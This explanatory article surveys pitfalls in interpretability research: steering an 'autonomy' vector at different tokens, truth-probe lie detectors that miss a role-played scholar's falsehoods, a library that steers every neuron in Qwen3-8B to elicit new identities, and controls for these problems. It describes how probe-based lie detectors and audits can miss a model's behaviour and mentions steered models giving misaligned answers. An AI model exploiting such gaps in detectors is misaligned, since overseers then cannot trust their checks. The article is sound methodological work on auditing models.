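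Yap also applied the autonomy vector to different sets of tokens. At strength 2, steering on all tokens increased the number of tool calls other than questions by 1.01 standard deviations. Steering only on the prompt increased it by 0.61, and steering only on the model's output had practically no effect (0.02). Apparently, whether the model asked a question or acted was determined before it began to write.

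Three of every four layers in this model are recurrent, meaning they carry a running summary of the text forward. Yap suggests that the model stores the decision in that summary while it reads. The result may not apply to other designs or traits, since Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 using only the tokens after the prompt. But it does mean that steering can fail because the vector was added at the wrong tokens. An auditor who added the autonomy vector only while the model was writing would have wrongly concluded that it had no effect.

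A description in words can be misleading too. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, much like the verbalizer Anthropic used in its audits. *Dreaming Vectors* used gradient descent to find two vectors that an oracle interpreted as the same concept, but only one of them steered the model's behaviour towards it. We can't estimate how often oracles fail from a single counterexample, but it shows that a confident description isn't enough to establish a causal role.

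### A scholar in the year 1500

Truth is an important test case because many proposed lie detectors rely on a direction that separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to play a European scholar in 1500. In this role, the models accepted 41% to 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes also scored these falsehoods as more true when the models played the role.

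Removing that direction reduced the effect of the role by only 0% to 13%. If the models' answers depended on the direction, removing it should have brought them back towards modern beliefs. For example, if a model accepts 5% of the falsehoods normally and 60% as the scholar, a 13% reduction in the effect would still leave it accepting about 53%.

Ghosh then tried a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when models wrote full sentences, and when light fine-tuning, rather than a prompt, created the character.

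The removal experiments don't rule out a role for truth. Ghosh tested only linear probes and is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. A model could hold the same information in a nonlinear form or in several redundant directions. Gilg and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma, where adding a preference vector controlled the model's choices but removing it changed almost none of them.

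*When role playing do models believe what they say* compared probe readings on claims that a historical character would have believed with readings on claims about the same topic that the character would have rejected. Both kinds of claim are false today, so any difference in the readings should come from the character's beliefs. Prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on their truth representation, whereas emergent misalignment shifted that representation broadly.

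This differs from Ghosh's finding that the probes follow a prompted role, perhaps because the studies compare different statements. In both studies, though, a model can adopt a character's beliefs in its answers without the truth direction being the main cause. A lie detector built on Ghosh's probes would tend to miss the scholar's errors because it would classify them as true.

### Pushing every neuron in Qwen3-8B

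Persona features are persuasive in large part because of striking transcripts in which a steered model says it is a bridge or a human software developer. Joshua Fonseca Rivera's *Neuron Persona Library* (October 2026) provides a way to judge how surprising such replies are. For each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, the project took the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, added it in one run and subtracted it in another, and asked the model "Who are you?"

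The model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%). One neuron in layer 7 made it answer, "I am a smallpox virus." Another 4.0% of replies were off topic.

The pushes were large. Each started at 1.25 times the typical length of an activation, with retries at 1, 0.75 and 0.5 times if the reply was incoherent. Even the weakest setting exceeds the 0.4 that Wang and colleagues used to search GPT-4o's features. The project generated 1,891,603 replies, so at least 38% of the pushes must have needed a weaker retry. Keeping the strongest coherent reply is a good way to find unusual replies, but the 3.9% applies only to this procedure.

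A researcher who tries $k$ directions with the same chance of success will find at least one new identity with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.039)^k$$

The probability of finding at least one new identity by chance is 55% with 20 directions, 86% with 50 and 98% with 100. If researchers try a hundred directions and show only the best result, a new identity is therefore almost no evidence that the direction represents a persona.

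The evidence is much stronger if the researcher predicts in advance which identity the model will claim. Suppose a researcher has named a feature "viruses" from the texts that activate it. Suppose also that a real virus feature makes the model claim to be a virus 80% of the time, and that 30 of the 884,736 replies in the library make that claim (the 80% and the 30 are invented). A claim to be a virus is then over 20,000 times more likely if the name is right than if the feature is like a randomly chosen neuron. If the researcher predicts only that the model will stop calling itself an AI, that result is about 20 times more likely if the name is right.

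Templeton and colleagues had identified the Golden Gate Bridge feature from text and images before steering with it led the model to describe itself as the bridge, so the feature's label is well supported. By contrast, a neuron in the library gets its persona label only once the reply is known.

The neurons aren't random noise, either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated contexts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. So a neuron that makes the model claim to be a virus might have something to do with viruses,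 even if the texts that activate it don't reveal this. The rate for truly random directions, or for SAE features, could be higher or lower than 3.9%.

Under strong steering, about a third of the replies change when the same prompts are batched differently, although 536 of 580 clear personas persisted across three batch arrangements. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned all the labels, and no human has checked them. The test used only one question, so nobody knows whether the personas would persist during other tasks, such as helping with a spreadsheet.

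In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen adapted the method to Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie often introduces itself as a historical person or a member of some profession even without steering, so counting personas doesn't measure the effect of steering. Breen treats a surprising reply as something to investigate further and tests selected neurons with two differently worded prompts.

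### Controls and the problems they leave

Each of these problems calls for a different check:

| Problem | Useful control | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A vector's effect changes with its strength | Score several behaviours at every strength, including natural ones | Changes in behaviours that nobody scored |
| Two vectors interact when added | Test the combination itself | Interactions in untested combinations |
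| A probe predicts a behaviour but doesn't control it | Steer and ablate, at prompt tokens and answer tokens separately | Backup routes and nonlinear copies of the information |
| The measure doesn't match the trait's name | Use several measures, and count inactivity and refusals separately | A mismatch that all the measures share |
| A striking reply could come from many directions | Name the feature first, then compare it with unselected features at the same strength on several prompts | A comparison set that is unlike the chosen feature |

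Scoring extra behaviours during a sweep is fairly easy, because it requires more grading but no new steering. Testing combinations is harder, because ten vectors can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, even if each vector has only one strength. Developers can test the few combinations they plan to use, but they can't infer from those that the others are safe.

Comparisons with unselected features work well when the behaviour is rare. In the replication on open models, Vetter and colleagues' random features almost never caused misaligned answers, so the strongest selected features stood out clearly. New identities are much more common under the neuron library's strong pushes, so a study of them needs more comparison directions and more prompts to show as clear a difference.

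An ablation that changes nothing is the hardest result to interpret, because other parts of the model may do the same job as the direction that was removed. Ghosh's experiments can't show whether this is the case or the truth direction is irrelevant. Removing larger sets of directions or using nonlinear methods would help, but the more a researcher removes, the more likely the model is to stop working properly.
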